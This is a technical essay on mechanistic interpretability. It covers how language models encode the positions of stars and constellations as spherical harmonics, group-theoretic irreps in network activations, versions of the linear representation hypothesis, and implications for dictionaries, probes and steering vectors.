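The sky is an example with continuous symmetry. In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) tested seven language models with 32 to 235 billion parameters on 188 celestial objects: 85 bright stars, the 88 official constellations, and 15 galaxies, nebulae and clusters. They put each object's name into 25 unfinished sentences about the object's neighbours, such as "the closest constellation to X is", and recorded the activations at the last word.

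They then fitted a linear map from the eight strongest principal components to the objects' positions on a unit sphere, and tested it on each object after leaving that object out of the fit. In six of the seven models, the map explained at best 65 to 85 per cent of the variance in position, and its lowest median error was 12 to 21 degrees. For comparison, a typical constellation has a radius of 10 to 15 degrees.

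Berdnikov and Liokumovich also considered a flat star chart with the celestial equivalents of longitude and latitude as its axes. Such a chart has to cut the sky somewhere, so neighbouring objects on either side of the cut would be far apart. They found no sign of this separation in the strongest components. For stars, distance from the centre of the sphere did not consistently match distance from Earth.

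### Spherical harmonics

If the co-occurrence of two celestial objects in text depends only on the angle between them, the group consists of all rotations in three dimensions. Rotating the sky about the axis through a star leaves that star in place, so many rotations take one star to another. Storan and colleagues therefore prove a second version of the theorem, in which each irrep occurs only once, leaving no choice among copies that could depend on the text.

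The coordinates in this version are spherical harmonics, the equivalent on a sphere of sine and cosine waves on a circle. There are 2l + 1 of them for each degree l. The three of degree 1 are the ordinary coordinates x, y and z of a point on the unit sphere. The five of degree 2 are, apart from constant factors, xy, yz, zx, x² − y² and 3z² − 1. The text gives degree l the weight

c_l = ½ ∫ C(t) P_l(t) dt,

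where t is the cosine of the angle between two objects and runs from −1 to 1. P_l is a fixed polynomial, with P₁ = t and P₂ = (3t² − 1)/2.

For example, if C is 1 for objects less than 60 degrees apart and 0 otherwise, the weights for degrees 1, 2 and 3 are about 0.19, 0.09 and 0.01. If C were proportional to t, only degree 1 would have a weight above zero. Higher degrees therefore appear when co-occurrence falls off more sharply with angle than a cosine does.

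Real objects satisfy these assumptions only approximately. Most rotations would move Sirius to a point with no named star, so the group acts on the sphere but not on the list of 188 objects. The theory treats the objects as an even sample of the sphere, so Storan and colleagues gave less weight to objects in crowded regions.

They reanalysed the activations that Berdnikov and Liokumovich released, using the similarities between activation vectors in place of M. The table shows how much of the variance in these similarities the angle between objects explains, and whether the principal components appear in order of harmonic degree.

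| Model | Layer analysed | Variance explained by angle | Components ordered by degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 90 of 94 | 0.581 | yes |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72 of 88 | 0.490 | yes |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 46 of 46 | 0.484 | yes |
| Qwen3-32B | 62 of 64 | 0.440 | roughly |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63 of 80 | 0.395 | roughly |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 56 of 56 | 0.238 | borderline |
| gpt-oss-120b | 31 of 36 | 0.072 | no |

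In Mistral Large 2, four components mainly matched degree 1, the next four matched degree 2, and degree 3 followed. To compare individual objects, Storan and colleagues searched the first four components for the three dimensions closest to the degree-1 harmonics. The average cosine between predicted and actual positions was 0.92. For degree 2, they searched components 5 to 12 and obtained 0.73. The same searches with shuffled objects gave 0.12 and 0.17, so the freedom to choose a subspace does not explain the match.

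Storan and colleagues argue, as a correction, that the representation consists of spherical harmonics instead of a sphere. The two descriptions are compatible, because the degree-1 harmonics are the sphere that Berdnikov and Liokumovich found. The higher harmonics bend this sphere into further dimensions, as the k = 2 wave bends the circle of months into a saddle. All the harmonics depend on a single underlying position, as the waves for the months do. Higher harmonics are also expected from smooth data. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) notes that principal component analysis can produce waves of several frequencies from data that vary smoothly, with the low frequencies explaining the most variance.

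### Stars, constellations and the wording of the prompt

The strongest component in Mistral Large 2 mainly separates stars from constellations rather than encoding position, which is why degree 1 is spread over four components instead of three. This component departs from the assumed symmetry, under which similarity depends only on the angle between two objects, not on their type.

The geometry also depends on the prompt. When Berdnikov and Liokumovich used general prompts, such as "the temperature of X is", the eight strongest components contained almost no information about position, and 32 contained only a weak signal. So a model's star vectors are not always arranged by position in the sky, at least not in their strongest components.

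The prompts about neighbours may explain the sphere. The prompts end just where the model has to name a nearby object, and objects that are close together share many neighbours. Activations near the output help determine the next word, so they could be similar for nearby objects because the same names are likely to follow. Most of the layers in the reanalysis are close to the output. Berdnikov and Liokumovich leave open whether the sphere's directions correspond to particular output words.

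No one has yet tested by intervention whether the models use any of these harmonics. One test would be to remove the degree-2 components and check whether the model names less suitable neighbours, with an equally large removal elsewhere as a control. Some indirect evidence suggests that the models can locate objects without a prominent sphere. When asked for coordinates and allowed to reason first, gpt-oss-120b located more than 70 per cent of the non-constellation objects to within one degree, although its activations had the weakest spherical structure. The other reasoning models were similarly accurate, whereas the linear map had errors of 12 to 21 degrees.

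### Four astronomy books out of 24

If the sphere comes from the statistics of text, it should also appear in word embeddings. Storan and colleagues looked for it in 24 old astronomy books, but kept only the four in which co-occurrence correlated significantly with the cosine of the angle between objects, with correlations from 0.22 to 0.45. Together these four books contain 131,000 words and symbols and mention 39 objects often enough to analyse. The three strongest components of their co-occurrence table matched the objects' true positions with an average cosine of 0.55, compared with 0.22 for shuffled objects.

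This selection makes the result much less informative. The cosine of the angle is exactly the pattern of similarity that degree-1 harmonics produce, so Storan and colleagues chose the books for nearly the same property they then measured. Shuffling the objects in the four chosen books does not correct for rejecting the other 20. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the selection, though. At a threshold of 5 per cent, about one of the 24 books should pass by luck, but four passed, all with p-values of about 0.01 or less. Some observing guides therefore do reflect the layout of the sky, which makes sense for books that lead the reader from one constellation to the next.

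The degree-2 harmonics are a fairer test because the selection did not target them directly. Their average cosine was 0.39, only slightly above 0.35, the 95th percentile of shuffled results.

General text showed no such structure. In the 17 million words of Wikipedia used for the months, the correlation with the cosine was 0.01, partly because names such as "Peacock" and "Mimosa" usually mean something else. To explain why the language models have a clearer sphere than the books, Storan and colleagues simulated larger collections of text with the same underlying statistics. A collection 32 to 64 times as large, or roughly 4 to 8 million words, would match the cosine of 0.92 in Mistral Large 2. A large model could easily have been trained on that much text about stargazing, but the simulation assumes that the statistics of the selected books are perfectly symmetric and that activations follow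 the same rule as word embeddings.

Storan and colleagues acknowledge that the second assumption is empirical, since their theorems cover word embeddings and not the activations of language models. They also expect many families of words to have no suitable symmetry. They chose months, chords and celestial objects because the statistics of these families demonstrably have one, so success in all three cases is weak evidence of how common families with such a symmetry are.

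## What the cases share and what they imply for the linear representation hypothesis

Researchers have looked for irreps in many kinds of network. The cases below differ in where the group came from and in whether anyone has shown that the network uses the irreps.

| Case | Group | Source of the group | Irreps found? | Do interventions show that the network uses them? | Would one direction be enough? |
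|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular networks | rotations in space | architecture | yes, by design | no ablations; retraining without some degrees lowered the error | only for scalars |
| Curve detectors in InceptionV1 | rotations by fixed angles | natural images | indirectly, through rotated copies | not tested | no |
| Addition modulo 113 | C₁₁₃ | task | yes | yes | no |
| Permutations of five objects | S₅ | task | yes | yes | only for the sign |
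| Multiplication modulo 165 | one group per layer of residues | task | yes, in the embedding | not tested | only for yes-or-no facts |
| Months and weekdays | C₁₂ and C₇ | text | approximately | yes for reading the month, no for adding to it | no |
| Numbers in language models | C₁₀₀ | text | yes, with a straight line as well | yes | only for odd and even |
| Chords in Bach | dihedral group of 24 elements | music | approximately | not tested | no |
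| Stars and constellations | rotations in space | text | approximately, in five of seven models | not tested | no |

The causal evidence is strongest where the task defines the group. Chughtai and colleagues repeated their ablations for all seven groups, in both ordinary networks and transformers. When they removed the parts of the activations that depend on ρ(ab) for the irreps a network had learned, the average loss was always higher than that of uniform guessing. When they kept only those parts, the average loss was between almost zero and 0.26. Among the cases where the group comes from text or music, only the experiments on months, weekdays and numbers changed a network's activations and measured its answers.

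A single direction can represent a one-dimensional irrep, such as the sign of a permutation or the wave that separates odd numbers from even ones. But every row of the table also includes an irrep with two or more dimensions. How much this challenges the linear representation hypothesis depends on which version of it is meant.

### Four versions of the hypothesis

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 447 new papers that used the term in 2025, up from 2 in 2022. Many of these papers assume the hypothesis to justify a method, without testing it. Yao and colleagues argue that the name covers several related claims, which differ in the mathematical object that represents a feature. The table lists four of these claims and shows how each object changes when we rewrite every activation vector h in new coordinates as Ah + t. The last column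 applies each claim to months that lie on a circle.

| Version | Claim | Effect of new coordinates | Months on a circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| displacement | a relation always adds the same vector v | v becomes Av | fails for "next month" |
| decoding | a linear function wᵀh reads the feature | w becomes (A⁻¹)ᵀw | holds for "is it August?", with a threshold |
| additive superposition | h = b + x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … | each W becomes AW, and each x stays the same | holds, with two coefficients |
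| subspace | the feature fills a subspace U of k dimensions | U becomes AU | holds, with k = 2 |

The displacement version fails because the step from one month to the next points in a different direction each time. If January is at (1, 0) and February is at (0.87, 0.5), the step between them is (−0.13, 0.5). July is at (−1, 0), and adding the same step gives (−1.13, 0.5), at an angle of 156 degrees. June is at 150 degrees and August is at 210, so the step moves July back towards June instead of forward to August.

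Constant displacements have a mixed record even for relations without a circular structure. Lee and colleagues recount that one set of word embeddings solved 75 per cent of a standard set of analogies but fewer than 30 per cent of a larger set. Other researchers found linear representations of relations that occur often in text, such as country and capital, but not of rarer ones, such as company and chief executive.

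Additive superposition and the subspace version of the hypothesis both hold unchanged for the circle. An irrep is a linear subspace, so finding one contradicts only the one-dimensional version. The same is true of the sphere of stars, which lies in a three-dimensional linear subspace. Berdnikov and Liokumovich present it as a curved structure of the kind that linear methods miss, but they found it with a linear map.

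For commutative groups, He and colleagues prove in a simplified setting that no axis within each plane is special. Random initial weights spread the neurons' angles uniformly around the plane, whichever irrep each neuron ends up with. Special axes could have saved the one-dimensional form of the linear representation hypothesis.

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Olah notes that if a feature's intensity scales its vector, any change of meaning must change the vector's angle. Irreps fit this description well when the group's matrices preserve length, because moving from March to April then rotates the vector without changing its length, and so its intensity stays the same.

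Olah also suggests testing whether something is one multi-dimensional feature or a collection of one-dimensional ones by checking whether the points in between mean anything. If a model placed midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday, that would favour a single feature. Experiments by Gupta and colleagues suggest that weekdays fail this test, since the model treated them as seven separate states. The irrep view still counts a plane as one unit, contrary to Olah's test, because the group C₇ only moves one day to another.

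Some representations do contradict linearity itself. In their survey, Lee and colleagues describe recurrent networks that represent a token's position in concentric layers, like an onion. The distance from the centre encodes the position, so it cannot also measure the feature's strength. Neither directions nor irreps describe this case in Olah's sense.

### Storing a feature and reading it

The table separates writing a feature into the activations from reading it out, because these can need different vectors. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) calls the two properties linear representation and linear accessibility. A model represents features linearly if the activation vector is a sum of representation vectors a, each multiplied by its feature's value. The features are linearly accessible if each one also has a probe vector b whose dot product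 with the activations equals that value to within a small error.

Linear probes can recover features exactly even when the features' representation vectors are not perpendicular. Suppose a model represents "cat" by (1, 0) and "happy" by (0.6, 0.8). These vectors are 53 degrees apart, so projecting onto the cat vector would also pick up some happiness. But the probe vectors (1, −0.75) for cat and (0, 1.25) for happy recover both values exactly, because each is perpendicular to the other feature's representation vector.

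Garg and colleagues prove that linear reading is the more demanding requirement. Let m be the number of features, k the largest number active at once, and d the number of dimensions. If later layers could use any decoding method, d would need to grow only as k log(m/k). With linear probes, d must grow at least as fast as (k²/log k) log(m/k), and growth as k² log m is enough. In both cases, a layer can store exponentially many features as long as few are active at once.

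For months, the distinction affects how many irreps a network needs. On a circle of radius 1, the best linear probe for August without a bias term returns 0.5 for August and −0.5 for February, where the right values are 1 and 0. An estimate that is off by 0.5 is useless by the standard of Garg and colleagues, although a threshold at 0.47 would pick out August. If the network also stores the constant and the other waves of C₁₂, a linear probe can recover August exactly, so a network that needs to read single months has a reason to keep the weaker irreps. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Olah similarly suspects that what looks like noise beyond the first few principal components may keep neighbouring points apart.

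If all seven irreps had equal strength, the twelve months would lie along perpendicular directions. The same space could then be described as one direction per month or as one subspace per irrep, just as the curve detectors can be described by their rotated copies or by their irreps.

### Changes of description and symmetries of the data

Yao and colleagues also use groups, but for a different purpose. Their group contains changes of description. Rewriting every activation vector in new coordinates and adjusting the next layer to match leaves the model's behaviour the same, so a claim about the model should survive the change. A symmetry of the data changes the input instead, for example from March to April, while the coordinates stay fixed. For an activation function φ, the two kinds of transformation are

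φ(x) → Aφ(x) + t for every input x, and

φ(gx) = ρ(g)φ(x).

The first needs no symmetry in the data, and the second is a substantive claim that can be false.

Yao and colleagues measure the strength of a claim by the largest group of redescriptions under which it stays true. By this standard, claims about irreps are strong. If we subtract the average activation and then change coordinates by an invertible matrix A, ρ(g) becomes Aρ(g)A⁻¹. This has the same trace, so the character, the dimension and the multiplicity of every irrep stay the same. The claim that months lie evenly on a circle is weaker, because A can stretch the circle into an ellipse. Cosines and principal components also depend on the coordinates.

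The difference matters in practice inside attention heads, which compare "query" and "key" vectors by their dot product. Stretching all the queries and shrinking all the keys to compensate leaves the model's function unchanged, so Yao and colleagues conclude that angles between keys are not properties of that function. The same objection would apply to a circle of months among the keys, but not to the irreps. This rescaling has no effect in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, so it does not rule out claims about angles there.

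A symmetry of the data can also supply the inner product that Yao and colleagues find missing from the hypothesis. An inner product is a rule for measuring lengths and angles, and they prove that one cannot convert probes into displacements, or the reverse, without choosing one. If a finite group acts on the activations, we can average any inner product over the group. The result is invariant under the group, and Schur's lemma implies that it is the only invariant inner product within one irrep, up to scale. If the months lie on an ellipse, this inner product makes the ellipse a circle. In the corresponding coordinates, the vectors that write the month and the probes that read it turn by the same rotations.

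### French and sarcastic

Concepts that have no symmetry are a serious problem for the general claim that irreps are the right default unit for features of every kind, because without symmetry every direction is a trivial irrep. Suppose a model stores "French" in one direction and "sarcastic" in another. "French plus sarcastic" and "French minus sarcastic" are trivial irreps too, so representation theory gives no basis for calling "French" a feature and "French plus sarcastic" a mixture, a distinction that any method for finding features has to make.

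A researcher could supply a group by hand, with one transformation that swaps French with English and another that swaps sarcastic with sincere. The French direction then changes sign under the first swap only, and the sarcastic direction under the second only, so they are different irreps and no mixture of them is an irrep. However, this result depends on which swaps the researcher chose, so choosing the group takes the place of choosing the features. For example, a transformation that exchanges sincere French texts with sarcastic English ones, and leaves all other texts alone, would single out the sum and the difference of the two directions instead.

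Sometimes the symmetry comes from the task itself. The survey by Lee and colleagues describes a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes distinguished black pieces from white ones with only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, but in the fourth of the network's seven layers they distinguished the current player's pieces from the opponent's with 99 per cent accuracy. The legal moves stay the same if we swap the colour of every piece and whose turn it is. This swap changes whether a piece is black or white, but not whether it belongs to the current player. We could therefore have guessed from this symmetry which distinction the network would represent linearly.

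Most of language lacks such a clean structure. Chen and colleagues note that joining pieces of text resembles the multiplication they studied because neither operation has an inverse. Adding text never removes what is already there. Such operations form monoids, whose representations need not split into irreps.

Irreps reduce to single directions where a concept has no symmetry, so adopting them as the default neither hurts nor helps the analysis of those concepts. A researcher still has to find the right directions by some other method.

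### Several copies of one irrep

The same freedom arises whenever an irrep occurs more than once, because symmetry does not determine how to divide its block into copies. The French and sarcastic features are the special case in which the irrep is one-dimensional and the group leaves every vector in it unchanged.

Given the sentence "The meeting moved from March to August," a model might store the old month in one plane and the new month in another. If the symmetry shifts both months together, the two planes are copies of the same irrep, and so is the plane that holds the sum of the two vectors, so the split into irreps is not unique. If the group also includes shifts of each month separately, the two planes are different irreps and the ambiguity disappears. A larger group therefore helps identify the features, as long as the model has that larger symmetry.

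Modular addition, the cleanest success for irreps, avoids this problem because each frequency occurs only once among the functions on a cyclic group, so there are no copies to choose between. In S₅ the standard irrep occurs four times, and the copies that the networks used varied. A language model can have far more copies. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, the vectors for the twelve months span at most twelve dimensions. We can define the shift by a month so that it leaves the remaining 4,084 or more dimensions unchanged, and they then all belong to one block of trivial irreps.

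Something besides symmetry has to divide such a block, just as energy separates hydrogen's repeated levels, and sparsity is one candidate. Yao and colleagues point out that if we mix the directions of a dictionary and apply the inverse mixing to the coefficients, the reconstruction doesn't change. A sparsity penalty on each coefficient removes nearly all of this freedom, so that we can only reorder the directions and flip their signs.

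Suppose the directions for "French" and "sarcastic" are perpendicular and each property has strength 1 when present. A text that is only French has a penalty of 1 in these directions. If we turn both axes by 45 degrees, the same text has two coefficients of 0.71 and a penalty of 1.41. A text that is both French and sarcastic has a penalty of 2 in the original directions, but still only 1.41 in the turned ones. The original directions therefore have the lower average penalty if fewer than about 41 per cent of the texts with either property have both. Sparsity recovers "French" because few French texts are sarcastic, but it might recover the mixture in a collection of French satire.

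A researcher can instead test a direction causally, by adding it to the activations and checking whether the output becomes French without becoming more sarcastic. The mixture fails this test. But the researcher must choose which behaviours to measure, and the test cannot distinguish two directions that affect all of those behaviours in the same way.

### Planes in superposition

Superposition can also prevent a group from acting on the activations at all. Three planes in a four-dimensional space can be arranged so that any two of them span the whole space. A matrix that leaves every vector in two of the planes unchanged must then be the identity, so it can't rotate the third. If the planes store the month, the weekday and the hour, no linear map on the activations can advance the month without changing the other two.

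The group can still act on the list of feature values, where each feature has its own entries. Irreps describe this list exactly, but they describe the activation vector only approximately because it is a compressed version of the list. Rotating the month's plane in the activations will disturb the other features somewhat. This does little harm if few features are active together, the same condition that makes superposition work for single directions.

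The capacity bounds of Garg and colleagues suggest why networks might not store features in planes. The required number of dimensions grows roughly with the square of the number of active features, but only with the logarithm of the number available. Storing a month in a plane usually takes two active coefficients, instead of the one needed when each month has its own direction. Suppose a network has a million features with twelve values each, like the month, and ten are active at a time. By the formula k² log m, where k is the number of active coefficients and m is the number available, storing these features in planes takes about 3.6 times as many dimensions as giving each of the twelve million values its own direction.

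This comparison is rough, because the formula leaves out a constant and guarantees only that enough dimensions are available. The comparison also assumes that the network needs to read each coefficient accurately and gains nothing from representing neighbouring months close together. If neighbouring months appear in similar contexts in text, as Karkada and colleagues found, training pushes their representations together regardless of capacity. Still, storage efficiency alone does not explain the circles.

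### Animals, attributes and family trees

Features can also share a subspace in a way that no dictionary captures. A model could have a thousand animal features, such as "elephant" and "parrot", in a subspace of only fifty dimensions. Fifty attribute directions, such as size and furriness, could span the same subspace. Some parts of the model would read the elephant direction to look up facts about elephants, while others would read the furriness direction to work out which animals might trigger an allergy.

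Each activation vector in this subspace can be written as a sum over animals or as a sum over attributes, but adding the two sums together would give twice the vector. A description that uses only attributes needs up to fifty connections for a lookup for elephants, and one that uses only animals needs up to a thousand for anything that reads size. Both kinds of feature are one-dimensional and linearly readable, but they can't be combined into one list whose coefficients are the values the model uses.

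Treating the attributes as the real features does not make the fact lookups any simpler to describe. The argument for treating them this way is that an elephant in this model is only a combination of attributes. A small pink elephant would differ from an ordinary one in two attributes, and no separate label would mark it as an elephant.

Irreps are little help here. A reshuffling of the animals can act linearly on the subspace only if it preserves every linear relation between their vectors. A thousand vectors in fifty dimensions satisfy at least 950 independent linear relations, and swapping elephants with parrots would break many of them. The curve detectors also have two useful descriptions, and a Fourier transform converts one into the other, but nothing so general relates the animals to their attributes.

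Hierarchies of concepts at least have a partial symmetry. For example, dog and cat are mammals, while eagle and parrot are birds. If we may swap dog with cat, eagle with parrot, and the whole mammal branch with the bird branch, the four-dimensional space splits into three irreps. One line stands for "animal", another for the contrast between mammals and birds, and a plane contains both the dog–cat contrast and the eagle–parrot contrast.

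Putting those last two contrasts into a single unit seems wrong for a language model, in which dogs and parrots have quite separate roles. Forbidding swaps of whole branches separates the two contrasts, but then "animal" and the mammal–bird contrast both become trivial irreps, and the symmetry no longer distinguishes them. Real hierarchies are also asymmetric, since their branches differ in size and members of the same branch, such as whales and dogs, are not interchangeable.

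The evidence for this kind of geometry is weak too. The survey by Lee and colleagues discusses a finding that the step from "animal" to "mammal" is nearly perpendicular to the vector for "animal", as the symmetric tree would predict. However, random vectors in a high-dimensional space are also nearly perpendicular, and whitening, a standard preprocessing step, can also produce near-right angles. A right angle is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned the hierarchy.

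### How much symmetry is enough

Exact symmetry is rare in text, but the theory can hold approximately without it. Storan and colleagues found that a single number for each interval between months explained 87 per cent of the variance in how often pairs of months co-occurred. Consecutive months were a median of 31 degrees apart in the first plane and 66 degrees apart in the second, compared with the 30 and 60 degrees that exact symmetry predicts. For the chorales, 95.8 per cent of the strongest plane lay in the block of the predicted irrep, compared with about 17 per cent for a random plane.

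The further a plane's eigenvalue is from the others, the less a disturbance tilts the plane. In the worked example for months, the eigenvalues for k = 1 and k = 2 differ by 1, but those for k = 4 and k = 5 differ by only 0.06. A disturbance of size 0.1 would hardly tilt the k = 1 plane, but it could completely mix the k = 4 and k = 5 planes. Approximate symmetry therefore gives good reason to expect the strongest irreps in a language model, but much less reason to expect the weak ones.

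Broken symmetry can also bring back preferred directions. Under exact symmetry, the two axes of a plane have equal strength. If summer and winter differ more sharply in text than spring and autumn do, the strengths differ, and the summer–winter axis becomes the first principal component. Later layers might then use only that axis to answer questions about temperature. Whether the plane or the axis is the better unit would depend on what those layers do, which a researcher can find out only by intervening.

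Researchers can also err by choosing the wrong group. The networks that Nguyen studied seemed to use every frequency for multiplication until the numbers were reordered to suit their multiplicative group. A failure to find irreps may therefore mean only that the researcher tried the wrong group. This makes the general claim hard to refute unless its defenders specify the group and its action before looking at the activations.

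### Dictionaries, probes and steering

For dictionaries, the simplest change is to the sparsity penalty. The usual penalty is lower when a dictionary splits a circle into many directions. For months on a circle of radius 1, it averages at least 1.24 with two perpendicular axes for the plane, but only 1 with twelve directions. One can instead penalise the length of each block of coefficients, √(x₁² + x₂²), which is 1 for every month whichever perpendicular axes the dictionary uses. The designer then has to choose the block sizes. A known group narrows these to a short list, and equivariant sparse autoencoders show that one can also learn a symmetry's matrix from the activations.

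Probes need a similar change. The result of a probe for the sine of the month's angle depends on an arbitrary choice of axis, so it is better to fit the sine and cosine together and report the error in the angle. A stronger test is to fit the matrix for "one month later" on some pairs of neighbouring months and use it to predict the later month in the pairs left out. This tests the group action as well as the positions of the points. Like other tests of a linear action, it is informative only if the months span few dimensions.

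A probe is also a poor choice of steering vector. In the example above of Garg and colleagues' distinction, adding the cat representation vector (1, 0) raises the cat reading by 1 and does not change the happy reading. Adding the cat probe vector (1, −0.75) raises the cat reading by 1.56 but also lowers the happy reading by 0.94. Yao and colleagues cite published work that nevertheless uses probe weights as steering vectors, on the grounds that both are lists of d numbers.

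Yao and colleagues also examine a well-known study of how language models refuse harmful requests, which estimated one vector and used it in two ways. The vector's length mattered when it was added to the activations, but only the line it lies on mattered when its direction was removed from them. Both interventions worked, but Yao and colleagues argue that they support different claims and so don't together establish a single "refusal direction" in one consistent sense.

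For a feature with two or more dimensions, an ablation should remove the whole irrep, and steering should apply the group's matrix. If P projects the centred activations onto the month's plane and R rotates that plane by 30 degrees, the intervention is

h → h + (R − I)Ph,

where h is measured from the average activation and I is the identity. This moves January to February and July to August, while adding a fixed vector moved July towards June. It also keeps the length of the month's vector, and so the strength of the feature. If the model's answers advance by one month from all twelve starting points, later layers respond to the group action across the whole circle.
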